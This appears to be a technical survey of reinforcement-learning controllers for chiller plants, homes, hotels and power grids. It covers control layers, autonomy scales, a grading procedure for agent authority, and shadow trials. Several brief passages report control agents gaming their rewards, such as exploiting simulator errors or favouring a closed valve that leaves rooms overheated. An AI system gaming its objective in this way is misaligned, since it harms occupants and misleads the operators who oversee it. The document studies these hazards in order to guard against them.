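# Levels of autonomy for reinforcement-learning controllers in buildings and energy systems

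## How a learned controller fits into a building or an energy network

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Over the past decade, engineers have applied it to heating, cooling and electricity networks, where a controller repeatedly makes the same kind of decision as weather and demand change. The learned controller, or agent, reads sensors and chooses or proposes actions. The same agent can advise an operator, wait for the operator's approval, or send commands by itself, so its authority over the equipment is separate from its skill. Most research on such agents has stayed in simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11%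 of the studies it covered had reached a real building.

### The chiller plant

A chiller plant makes cold water for a large building or a campus. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) divides such a plant into two halves that exchange heat but no water. On the chilled-water side, pumps push cold water through coils inside the building, where it absorbs heat from the indoor air and returns warmer. The chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, move that heat into a second loop of "condenser water". Other pumps carry the condenser water to outdoor cooling towers, where part of it evaporates and cools the rest. Evaporation alone cannot cool the water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth in moving air.

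Colder condenser water lets the chillers run more efficiently, but the tower fans must turn faster to produce it. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so doubling the speed takes eight times the power. The balance that uses the least electricity therefore changes with the weather, the number of machines running and the load, meaning the heat that the plant has to remove.

A building management system is the software and hardware that read a building's sensors and command its equipment. Engineers program it with a rule-based controller, called the "sequence of operations" in chiller plants. Its fixed rules determine when each chiller, tower and pump starts or stops, and supply the setpoints, the target values that lower-level controllers try to hold. An operator watches the system and can override it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru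 and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials in which an agent from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane controlled a three-chiller plant in place of the rules.

### Local loops and the supervisory layer

Local loops form the fast, lower layer of control. A chiller has a setpoint for the water leaving it, perhaps 7 °C. A sensor measures the actual temperature, and a small controller changes the compressor speed to shrink the difference. The usual method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. With e for the error, the gap between setpoint and reading, the correction is

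u = Kp · e + Ki · (e accumulated over time) + Kd · (rate of change of e)

where the three K values are gains that a technician tunes. The accumulated term removes the steady offset that a purely proportional correction would leave behind. Heating and cooling equipment responds slowly, so technicians usually leave the third term out, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note.

The supervisory layer sits above these loops and chooses their setpoints at intervals of minutes to hours. In the chiller plant, this layer is the rule-based controller. A learned agent usually replaces only this layer, but it can also tune the gains of a PID loop, replace the loop altogether, or work alongside an optimiser that plans ahead with a model of the building. Choosing setpoints requires little change to the plant by comparison, because the existing loops still do the rest of the control.

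Some evidence suggests that agents also learn more easily when they choose setpoints than when they drive actuators directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Building Control* (2025) compared the two approaches in two simulated buildings. The agents that chose setpoints needed 48–79% fewer training steps, and their control signals varied 38% less. They reduced discomfort by more than 99% but raised energy costs by about 5%, while the agents that drove actuators directly reduced discomfort by more than 80% and raised energy costs by 1.8–3.2%.

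Some agents act below the supervisory layer. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel system in which the agent computes the position of each chilled-water valve, a job that a local loop normally does. Operators should judge such a system differently from one that writes setpoints, because a poor choice would affect the chilled water directly, with no local loop in between.

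Keeping the local layer can also cause problems. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that ran for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Every hour it sent a temperature setpoint to the thermostat, while the manufacturer's controls ran the heat pump. The agent planned how much electric power the heat pump would use, but the thermostat accepted only temperatures in half-degree steps, and its sensor was in a different place from the agent's. The heat pump's power use sometimes differed greatly from the plan.

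Electricity networks have a similar layered structure. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) traces it from automatic responses at each generator up to the slower scheduling of power stations. The control-room operator, like the chiller-plant operator in a building, supervises the system, and must keep every transmission line below the load at which it overheats. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys agents that could help with this task. They reroute power by switching lines in or out or rearranging the connections inside a substation, which avoids paying generators to change their output. The agents have learned mainly in a simulator that advances in five-minute steps.

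Replacing a supervisory layer with a learned controller does not always gain much. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, simulated a plant with two chillers and no storage. Their agent matched an exhaustive hour-by-hour search for the best settings, but a simple rule (keep condenser water 4 °C above the wet-bulb temperature) came within about 1.3% of that optimum. Adding a tank of chilled water widened the margin. The agent then cut weekly costs by 7.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best rule and 17.4% for a schedule with perfect foresight. Luo and colleagues measured larger energy savings, about 9% and 13%, at two real facilities, so the simulated figures are not an upper limit. They are still a good reason to improve the existing rules and see what margin remains before giving an agent authority over the plant.

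### State, action, reward and policy

The state is the list of numbers that the agent receives at each step. For the chiller plant's state, the engineers selected 50 of the 176 available readings, including temperatures, flow rates, and whether each machine is on. A new set arrives every five minutes.

The action is the set of commands that the agent returns. Here it has twelve parts, including a temperature setpoint for each chiller (40–52 °F, or roughly 4–11 °C), a flow rate for the condenser water, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps to run.

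The reward is the score. Luo and colleagues defined it as the negative of the energy that the plant uses in each five-minute step, so that lower consumption earns a higher score. A policy is the mapping from states to actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. For the real plant the engineers replaced this sum with average power over a fixed period ahead, 15 minutes in the live trials, partly because facility managers found a fixed horizon easier to understand.

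Rewarding a controller only for low energy use is risky, because a plant uses the least energy when it is off. Ali and colleagues encountered this problem with a single valve. A bonus for consuming less than a target would have rewarded the controller for keeping the valve closed while the room overheated, so they set the bonus to zero.

Two kinds of constraint rule out such solutions. An action constraint limits the command itself, for example "this chiller's setpoint must not exceed 42 °F", so software can check it before sending the command. An observation constraint limits a future sensor reading, for example "the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F over the coming period". Weather and load also affect that reading, so the agent can only predict whether an action will respect the limit. The chiller plant had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. At each step the agent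 generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied all the action constraints, discarded those that its neural networks predicted would breach an observation constraint, and usually sent the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use. The building management system then ran its own safety checks and could alter the command before it reached the equipment.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

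Some policies stop learning before they are deployed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a digital twin, a simulation of a specific house, then ran the best one in the real house without further training. It kept indoor temperatures within the comfort limits. A frozen policy like this is easier to approve because the version that passes the tests is the version that runs, but it doesn't adapt when the building changes.

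Other policies continue to learn after deployment. Engineers retrained the chiller-plant agent's model every day on all the data collected so far, and in about 5% of its decisions the agent tried a promising but uncertain action to gain information. The agent in the Indiana house updated itself every two hours on the first day and every 24 hours after that. One of its learned parameters, the effective area through which sunshine warms the house, drifted below zero, which would mean that sunshine cooled the house. Most of the parameters were still changing at the end of the month.

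The occupants of that house reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, after indoor temperatures had dropped and while the agent was adjusting quickly. The other two came when the house was at the 18 °C the occupants had requested for that hour, so continued learning is unlikely to explain them. The agent used an estimated 20.9% less energy than a constant setpoint, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2.6% to 38.3%. By the thirtieth day, the controller was different from the one an operator would have approved on the first day, and the energy bill would not have revealed the faulty parameter.

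Ali and colleagues' first hotel agent was frozen, but their second retrains at 2 a.m. each day on recorded data, with a penalty for departing from the current policy's actions. An evaluator scores each new version on days held back from training before it replaces the old one, and staff can restore the earlier file afterwards. Both agents have so far run only in shadow, meaning the system logs their actions but never executes them. Ali and colleagues also list the DeepMind and Trane controller as "frozen" with periodic updates, although Luo and colleagues describe daily retraining. The label is evidently loose, so an approver should ask for the update schedule.

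### What makes physical equipment different

A controller's mistakes can do physical harm, unlike a bad move in a game. Starting and stopping too often wears out chillers, so the operators of the chiller plant allowed a chiller to switch on or off no more than once every two hours. On a power grid, an overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground, and disconnecting it shifts its power onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. In homes and hotels, the usual harm is discomfort, which is milder but affects people who never agreed to take part in an experiment.

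The effects of control actions are also delayed. Before switching off a chiller, a controller has to predict whether the remaining chillers can meet the load for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules for that decision and used the learned model only for decisions whose effects appear within about 15 minutes. Delay is a greater problem with underfloor heating because the floor stores heat and keeps releasing it after the heat pump reduces its output.

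The equipment and its sensors change as well. Dirt and mineral scale slowly reduce a chiller's efficiency, which jumps when someone cleans it. Temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. In one case a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, which was the one used for the 45 °F limit. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F by the main sensor. The correction was sound, but an operator who looked only at the setpoint could easily have mistaken it for a violation.

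Finally, the agent has no safe place to explore. Chervonyi and colleagues point out that engineers must negotiate with the facility over how much an agent may experiment, and that managers want it to stop soon. The substitutes are imperfect:

- Old records show too little variety. The rule-based controller had repeated many of the same actions, so models trained on its logs gave predictions that hardly changed with the action. Engineers eventually discarded those logs, which were about ten times larger than the agent's own, and relied on the agent's data, at roughly 300 samples a day.
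- Simulators contain errors that agents exploit. Zhao and colleagues report that their agents quickly found any physically impossible source of free cooling in the model. In the hotel project, a simulator built from past data had valve opening and energy use moving in opposite directions for 26 of 45 units.

Some learning and much of the testing must therefore happen on working equipment, with people inside the building.

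### Time scales

The time available for human judgement varies greatly between processes. Protection relays, which disconnect a faulty power line, act within a fraction of a second. The table lists other processes from fastest to slowest.

| Process | Time scale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning generators release stored energy after a sudden loss of supply | Immediate | Dall'Anese and colleagues |
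| Generator controls stop the fall in grid frequency | Seconds | Dall'Anese and colleagues |
| Automatic generation control restores the frequency | Tens of seconds to minutes | Dall'Anese and colleagues |
| Water flow in the chiller plant reaches a new setpoint | About 5 minutes | Luo and colleagues |
| The agent in the house sends a new heating setpoint | 1 hour | Mulayim and colleagues |
| A chiller may start or stop again | 2 hours | Luo and colleagues |
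| Staff change the order in which chillers start | Weeks | Luo and colleagues |

A relay acts too quickly for anyone to approve its actions, so engineers settle its logic in advance. A person has plenty of time to read and approve an hourly heating setpoint. The chiller plant's temperatures also change slowly enough for an operator to follow, but an agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, each with up to twelve parts. Approving all of them would leave the operator little time for anything else.

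In a human-operated plant, the agent may inform or advise, but a person decides on and carries out every action. In a human-in-the-loop plant, the agent prepares an action that takes effect only after a person approves it. In a fully autonomous plant, the agent has write authority, which is the technical permission to send commands that the equipment will execute. Its actions take effect without approval, while people monitor and can take over.

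## Grading how much authority the agent holds

Write authority matters most in grading an agent's role in a plant, but two agents that both act without approval can differ in how quickly an operator can stop them, how far they can move a setpoint, and whether they still run last month's policy. Engineers and psychologists have published scales for such differences since the 1970s. These scales measure different things and sometimes use the same name for opposite arrangements, so "level 4" or "human-in-the-loop" means little without the name of the scale.

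### Levels and stages

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater machinery. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles that people operate from a distance, and described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, reprinted the levels in a shorter form, which runs roughly as follows:

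1. The computer offers no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only when its own program calls for it.
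10. It acts without consulting or informing the person at all.

An adviser that displays a recommended water temperature is at level 4 if the operator types the value in, and at level 5 if the operator presses a button and the software sends it. Level 6 can look almost the same on the screen, perhaps with a countdown beside the button, but the software sends the value when the time runs out unless the operator objects, even if the operator is on the telephone. Only level 5 is human-in-the-loop control. An action at level 6 takes effect without approval, so it belongs with full autonomy however long the countdown is.

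The ten levels combine several different scales. Levels 2 to 4 concern how far the computer narrows the choice, and levels 5 and 6 concern permission to act. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer tells the person afterwards, so moving an agent from level 7 to level 8 gives it no more control over a valve.

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by grading automation separately for four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A chiller-plant adviser might be highly automated in the first three stages and not automated at all in the fourth. A PID loop has almost the opposite profile, since it reads one sensor, does very little analysis and moves the equipment entirely by itself. Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They judged those choices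 mainly by their effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. A site that automates its analysis heavily can also use the profile to record that the agent cannot operate the plant.

### Scales written for AI systems

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for assessors from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis, use four levels:

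- Under "human control" the AI only assists, and starts nothing without confirmation.
- Under "human-in-the-loop" it is semi-autonomous but cannot complete a task without a person.
- Under "human-on-the-loop" it normally works alone while people supervise.
- Under "human-out-of-the-loop" people decide only whether to use it and perhaps give it a destination, as with a robot vacuum cleaner.

These levels are hard to apply to a plant. Both "human control" and "human-in-the-loop" require confirmation, so an approval button could fall under either. The description of "human-in-the-loop" also mentions people correcting automatic decisions afterwards, which implies that some decisions take effect without confirmation. In this catalogue, an automated lending decision counts as "human-on-the-loop" provided that someone can override it afterwards. A bank can reverse a refused loan, but nobody can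 undo an hour of overheating in a server room, so the chance to correct an action later should count for much less when grading a cooling agent.

The catalogue is stronger on documentation. Poretschkin and colleagues expect the developer to justify the chosen level and explain what it means in practice. The developer must record who may override the system, which functions staff can shut down separately, and how the resulting outage would be handled on site.

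*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three modes of control. The paper comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. In "AI-assisted full human control", the AI gathers and combines information and may select an action, but the operator carries it out. In "joint human-AI decision-making", the AI and the operator can each observe, decide and act independently, and must keep each other informed about who is doing what. In "full AI-based control", the AI provides self-contained functions that the operator combines to accomplish a task.

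In the basic form of joint decision-making, the AI acts without anyone's permission. A control room that orders a "joint" system and expects to approve each action could therefore find the agent switching lines without approval. In a variation, the AI gives specific advice that the operator can accept, reject or modify, which may suit periods when the operator and the AI are learning from each other. Even under full AI-based control, an operator still chooses which functions to run, and the system needs a way to return to detailed manual control after a fault.

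*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes approval from supervision most clearly. Under "human-in-the-loop" control, the system cannot act without a person's approval. Under "human-on-the-loop" control, the system runs on its own, but a supervisor can interrupt it, override it or retake control. The paper adds "human-out-of-the-loop" control for jobs such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, where preset constraints and fallbacks have to replace human reactions.

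In their remaining mode, "human-in-command", people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds. This mode does not belong on the same scale as the others, because somebody sets goals and limits for every agent, including one that nobody routinely watches. Sharma and Pursiainen partly allow for this by treating the modes as complementary, so one system may switch between them or use several at once.

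ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), uses "autonomous" far more narrowly than most engineers do, reserving it for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. An "automated" system works without human intervention under specified conditions, and a "heteronomous" one operates under outside intervention, control or oversight. Engineers had written the chiller-plant agent's reward, so it could not replace energy use with another goal. By this standard, it was automated and heteronomous, even while it sent its own commands.

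*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists six levels from the same standard:

- No automation: the operator has full control.
- Assistance: the system helps the operator.
- Partial automation: some sub-functions run by themselves while an external agent keeps control of the system.
- Conditional automation: the system performs a specific job continuously, and an external agent stands ready to take over.
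- High automation: the system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention.
- Full automation: it performs the entire mission that way.

None of these levels includes an approval step. The "external agent" can be a rule-based program rather than a person, as in the chiller plant, where the building management system checked the reinforcement-learning agent's commands. A buyer offered "conditional automation" should find out whether the supervisor on standby is an operator or another program.

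The table lines up the scales by who decides and who acts. The match is approximate, and it omits "human-in-command", which concerns limits.

| Scale | A person carries out the action | Software acts after approval | The agent acts without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Levels 1–4 | Level 5 | Levels 6–10 |
| Poretschkin and colleagues | Human control | Human control or human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop, human-out-of-the-loop |
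| Leyli-abadi and colleagues | AI-assisted full human control | A variation of joint decision-making | Joint decision-making, full AI-based control |
| Sharma and Pursiainen | No separate mode | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop, human-out-of-the-loop |
| ISO/IEC | No automation, assistance | No separate level | Conditional, high and full automation; sub-functions under partial automation |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts recent scales for AI agents in general by whether they centre on the tasks an agent can perform, the agent's role beside the user, or the role left to the user. A task-based scale tends to rise with the agent's ability, while one based on the user's role can treat autonomy as a separate design choice. Scales based on the user's role suit a plant better, since the same policy can advise at first and send commands later.

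### The several meanings of "human-in-the-loop"

The term "human-in-the-loop" covers very different amounts of control. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* uses it to mean supervision by one or more people, as with autonomous vehicles. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) notes that people often use it both for overseeing a system and for weighing its output alongside other information before acting. A supervisor who watches an agent run and an operator who reads its forecast would both qualify, although neither approves a command.

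In buildings, the person in the loop is often an occupant. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (Liang, Say and de Nijs, 2025) simulates an agent that switches air conditioning on and off in response to electricity prices, weather and occupancy. The system records +1 when an occupant overrides the agent by switching the air conditioning on, −1 when an occupant switches it off, and 0 when nobody intervenes. Recent values become part of the agent's state, and it learns to choose actions that occupants are less likely to override.

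The agent acts without approval, so it is fully autonomous with an occupant override. Occupants can change what the equipment does by overriding the agent, but they do not review its actions in advance, and the absence of an override may only mean that they were asleep. They judge comfort and could not be expected to notice that a compressor was starting too often. Liang and colleagues aim to reduce manual adjustments over time, which is reasonable for comfort feedback but would not be if the adjustments were safety approvals.

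Robotics supplies yet another meaning. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, built a two-armed robot whose controller can blend its own command with the operator's:

u = α · u_human + β · u_robot, with α + β = 1

The weights α and β are fixed in advance for each skill and each stage of its execution. Blending works well for positioning a drill, where the robot adds precision to the operator's rough guidance, but it would be a poor model for approving setpoints. If an operator requested water at 6 °C, the agent proposed 8 °C and each weight were one half, the chiller would receive a setpoint of 7 °C, which neither chose.

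A buyer who reads "human-in-the-loop" in a specification should ask whether a command reaches the equipment if the person does nothing. If it does, the system has no approval step.

### A grading procedure

The procedure grades each type of action separately. Similarly, the six levels of driving automation apply to particular automation systems inside a vehicle, and *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) describes the belief that they apply to the vehicle itself as a common misconception. For a chiller plant, an assessor might list water-temperature setpoints, flow rates, and starting or stopping a chiller as separate entries, then answer seven questions about each.

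1. Who proposes the action? It may be the agent, the rule-based controller or a person.
2. Who selects it? An operator who receives a single proposal can only accept or refuse it, while one who receives several plans makes more of the decision.
3. Who executes it? The answer is whichever person or software account sends the command that the equipment follows.
4. Who can veto it, and how fast? The assessor should time the whole path, from noticing a problem to the equipment following a different command.
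5. Who sets the bounds, and who can change them? An agent that may set chilled water anywhere from 40 to 52 °F holds more authority than one confined to 44–46 °F, even if both act without approval.
6. Who may restart the agent after a stop? If it resumes by itself when an alarm clears, the operator has only paused it.
7. Is it still learning? If so, the grade needs a review date.

The veto question needs the most care, because stopping the software does not always undo its action. An operator at the DeepMind and Trane plant might have cancelled the agent's control at once but still had to wait to restart a stopped chiller, because of the two-hour limit on switching chillers. A setpoint change is easier to undo. The AI Standards Hub advises developers to identify the points where control may need to pass between an AI system and a person or other external agent. For a chiller, one such point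 should come before the stop command.

The answers about selection and execution then determine whether the basic grade is human-operated, human-in-the-loop or fully autonomous. A command that is sent if nobody responds to a countdown counts as fully autonomous, and an agent whose output goes only to a log has no operating authority. A complete entry lists the other answers after the grade and might read "condenser-water setpoint: fully autonomous within 18–24 °C, operator stop in one minute, restart by the shift supervisor, frozen policy".

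### Five systems graded

Google's two cooling systems did the same task with different amounts of authority. The 2016 system recommended settings, which data-centre staff checked and carried out. The 2018 system sent commands itself within limits that staff had set, and staff could return the site to its ordinary rules at any time. The table compares these systems with a hotel valve controller running in shadow mode; GridOptions, which suggests ways to relieve overloaded power lines; and the DeepMind and Trane controller. A dash means the question does not apply because the system sends no commands. "Ask" marks an answer that an assessor should get from the site.

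| System | Proposes | Selects | Executes | Veto | Bounds | Restart | Still learning? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel valves, in shadow | Agent | Existing controls | Existing controls | — | — | — | Second version, nightly | No operating authority |
| GridOptions | Software | Operator | Operator | Operator declines to act | — | — | No, it uses optimisation | Human-operated |
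| Google, 2016 | Agent | Operator | Operator | Operator declines to act | — | — | Ask | Human-operated |
| Google, 2018 | Agent | Agent | Agent, through local controls | Local checks; operator can leave at any time | Operators | Ask | Yes; ask how often | Fully autonomous |
| DeepMind and Trane | Agent | Agent | Agent, through the building management system | Software checks first; operator can override | Engineers and site staff | Ask | Yes, daily | Fully autonomous for setpoints |

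Google's 2016 system was human-operated because staff carried out the changes it recommended, though many people would call it human-in-the-loop because staff also reviewed the recommendations. The distinction affects security as well as workload. An approval button requires a connection through which the system can command the plant, which a system that only displays advice does not need. A software fault or an intruder might use that connection without anyone pressing the button.

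GridOptions shows operators several plans with their advantages and disadvantages, which gives them more choice than accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues place it in the AI-assisted full human control mode, and want it to demonstrate reliability, robustness and explainability before anyone explores the other modes.

None of the published scales fits the hotel controller well, because they describe how a computer and a person share a job. An agent in shadow running logs its calculations but has no part in the job. A separate grade for shadow running prevents the common overstatement of counting months of logged calculations as months of operation.

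### Hard cases

Google's 2018 system was autonomous. Its operators did not approve individual commands, but they could end the agent's control at any time. Poretschkin and colleagues would probably class such a system as "human-on-the-loop", and ISO/IEC would call it heteronomous. Even when operators are allowed to take over at any time, an assessor still has to measure how long the change of control takes.

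Different decisions in a single plant can have different grades. The DeepMind and Trane agent's grade applies only to setpoints, because hand-written rules and staff controlled chiller starts. Beneath these, local control loops ran without anyone's approval, as they do in a plant with no agent.

The right grade can also depend on conditions. The operator of Chen and colleagues' robot chooses manual, shared or automatic control for each skill. In laboratory tests, automatic control performed best when the robot was well calibrated, but shared control worked better when disturbances were too large for the automatic routine to correct. An agent might similarly hold write authority in ordinary weather and lose it during a heatwave outside its training data. If a site must give the whole agent one grade, the safest choice is the highest grade that any of its actions can reach.

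Status labels can understate or overstate the agent's authority. A screen may show "advisory" while the agent's account still has permission to change setpoints, perhaps because an engineer enabled it for a test. The assessor should then grade the action as fully autonomous until someone removes the permission. Labels that overstate authority are also common enough to check for. Many building management systems use BACnet, a communication standard that gives each commandable point sixteen priority slots. The equipment follows the highest-priority slot that holds a value, so a technician's forgotten manual override can outrank the agent's commands for weeks while the screen shows "AI control".

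The assessor can find most of these mismatches by reading the account's permissions, comparing the agent's log with the commands the equipment received, and having the agent attempt a small, harmless change with an operator present. It also helps to write down which command takes priority when two conflict. Chen and colleagues put the emergency stop first, followed by limits on workspace and force, the operator's override, and finally the automatic controller. Their operator can overrule the robot but cannot override the limits in protected states. A plant manager may want a different order, but should know which one is in force.

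An approval step can also weaken while every permission stays the same. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that people who overestimate an AI system may stop supervising it properly, giving it more autonomy than its designers intended. If an operator approves every proposal within a second, the grading procedure still gives "human-in-the-loop", but in practice the agent is making the decisions. The seven questions identify who holds authority, but finding out whether operators use theirs requires observing them.

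### The objection to single-number levels

Some critics think levels do harm even when everyone agrees on the scale. According to a critique from STS Roundtable, one-dimensional levels can represent only cases in which more automation means less human control. The critics also think the levels imply that full automation is the goal, and that the division into four stages did not change this. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

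A plant can automate more decisions while giving people more control over its limits. Suppose a site lets an agent make every five-minute setpoint decision but also narrows the permitted range, installs a faster stop and requires a supervisor to authorise each restart. A single autonomy score would reflect only the loss of human approval over setpoints. A manager who treated that score as a measure of progress might also push the agent towards the next level when a better alarm would do more good.

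In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied to similar doubts from the human-factors researcher David Kaber about whether stages and levels help designers. The defence rests on a trade-off in which more automation generally improves routine work and reduces workload, but leaves people less prepared when the automation fails. Designers need a way to measure the degree of automation to use that finding. Wickens argued that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others could answer some of Kaber's concerns, but not all.

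The reply justifies using levels to compare designs, and a short grade is also convenient in a contract or on a control-room screen. But it doesn't justify giving a grade alone, because two suppliers could both truthfully offer level 7 with agents that hold different authority. One agent could change the chilled-water temperature by 12 °F and restart itself after a fault, while the other could change it by only 2 °F and would stay off until a supervisor returned it to service.

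## Shadow trials and advice to human operators

An agent can run in shadow, where its proposals are only logged, or as an adviser, where an operator sees them. In both cases the existing controls or the operator stay in charge, so a poor proposal does little harm. A shadow trial tests the software and the proposals. An advisory trial also tests whether operators can use the proposals, and shows what happens to the plant when they follow one.

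### Shadow running

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a shadow trial only after engineers have tested a policy on held-out scenarios, stress-tested it in a simulator and run it in a digital twin. The policy then controls a small part of the real system and takes over the rest only once the engineers have tested their monitoring and their procedure for switching back to the old controller.

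Live data expose faults that a simulator tends to hide, such as missing readings, a sensor reporting in the wrong units, or a decision that arrives too late. An engineer can also use the log to see how far the agent's proposals depart from the existing control, and can examine the strangest ones before any reach the equipment.

The log of a shadow trial does not show what the agent's proposals would have done. Suppose the agent proposes closing a cooling valve to 10% while the existing controls hold it at 50%. The temperature recorded five minutes later is the result of the 50% setting. The agent then makes its next proposal for a room that another controller has kept cool, so its errors never build up. Every temperature in the log may be comfortable even if the agent would have let the room overheat within an hour.

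### The hotel valve trial

In November 2026, Ali and colleagues published a detailed account of a shadow trial in a hotel. Their first agent, a frozen policy, has run in shadow on 104 cooling and ventilation units since 19 September 2026. Every five minutes it reads 21 values for each unit, including temperatures, humidity and weather, and proposes a position for the chilled-water valve between 0% (closed) and 100% (fully open).

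Each proposal passes through fixed limits that the agent cannot change by learning. The main one is a rate clamp, which keeps each new command within 10 percentage points of the last one executed. If a valve is at 40% and the agent proposes 85%, the command becomes 50%, and the full move takes at least five cycles. A second limit, the dwell guard, holds a position for three cycles and blocks changes smaller than 2%. These limits slow mistakes but do not prevent them. An agent that kept proposing 0% could still close a fully open valve in ten steps.

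The clamp keeps each proposal within 10 points of the last executed command, whichever controller issued it. In a shadow trial, the existing control system issues every executed command, so the clamped proposals always stay close to its last command. An assessor who wants to know how the agent would behave in charge should therefore read the unclamped proposals.

The software also keeps each unit in either shadow or active mode. A unit can become active after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 0.40, or when an operator promotes it. If the measured rate reaches 0.60, the unit automatically returns to shadow. Promotion must use a prediction because an agent in shadow has not yet caused any violations to measure. The gap between the two thresholds makes a unit less likely to switch back and forth between modes.

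The promotion rule looks lenient. Five hours is only 60 decisions, which could all fall on one mild night, and the rule allows violations in almost 40% of cases. The thresholds may partly reflect a strict definition of comfort. In a simulation of one unit, the agent cut comfort violations from 57.4% to 42.3%. If the promotion rule counts violations the same way, that agent would have narrowly failed it, and the control it replaced would have come close to demotion. Sites should check that definition before copying the thresholds.

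Even after promotion, the agent can control a unit only if that unit is registered as "live", because the software connected to the building management system sends commands only for live units. The engineers confirmed that no command sent so far came from the agent. An assessor should find out who can change the register, because it affects when the agent takes control more than the five-hour rule does.

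Tests also exposed a labelling fault before it reached production. Of the 104 units, 78 showed the status "ACTIVE" while the software was still withholding every command. Staff who believed the status would have credited the agent with results that the existing controls had produced.

The first live observations were mixed:

- Proposed valve openings generally rose with room temperature, as they should (a correlation of 0.55).
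- The rate clamp rarely had to intervene.
- On fan-coil units, which blow room air over a chilled-water coil, the proposals jumped between extremes. The agent had never trained on units of this kind that measure only the room's temperature.
- The fan was off in 23% of the fan-coil readings, although the earlier data had shown the fans as always on.
- An energy meter needed repair, so nobody could yet calculate the effect on energy use.

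The trial thus found an untrained type of equipment, a flaw in the data and a broken meter without affecting a single guest.

### Five levels of evidence

Ali and colleagues rank their evidence in five levels, according to what each kind of test can establish.

| Level | What the engineers do | What the result is about | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator comparison | Start the agent and the existing control from the same simulated conditions | The simulator | Complete for the first agent |
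| Offline metrics | Score the agent's choices on recorded days held back from training | The policy's relation to past data | Sixty recorded days replayed for the second agent |
| Shadow reconciliation | Check live proposals against the building's readings | The proposals | Under way |
| Active pilot | Let the agent control the equipment | Comfort and energy use | Not started |
| Certification | Compare metered energy with a model of what the building would otherwise have used | Savings | Model built, savings not yet measured |

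The second level consists of four metrics. The first measures the distance between the agent's valve positions and the recorded ones. The second compares the agent's forecasts of future reward with the rewards that followed, and a large error disqualifies any score based on those forecasts. The third estimates the policy's long-run reward from the log, and the engineers trust it only as a rough indication of direction. The fourth looks at proposals that differ from the existing control by at least 5 points and counts how many differ in a physically sensible direction, such as more cooling for a warm room. None of the four metrics measures comfort or energy use with the agent in charge.

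Replaying sixty days of records took two and a half days and showed that, under the original design, the second agent drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing valve positions. The engineers therefore tied each new version to the policy already in use. Over four weeks, the median distance from the first agent's choices must now stay within 5 points, and fewer than 10% of commands may be at the extremes. The engineers set these criteria in advance, along with others on forecast accuracy, sensible departures and software errors.

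Passing would show that the agent is fit to take control, in that it runs reliably, stays near familiar behaviour and departs from it in reasonable directions. It would not show that the agent performs better than the existing controls, because neither replay nor shadow running can measure how rooms and energy use respond when the agent departs from them. An agent that stays close to recorded behaviour is also easier to check against the log, but it has less room to improve on that behaviour. Ali and colleagues therefore leave any claim of better performance to an active pilot, in which the agent and the existing controls would run the hotel on alternate days.

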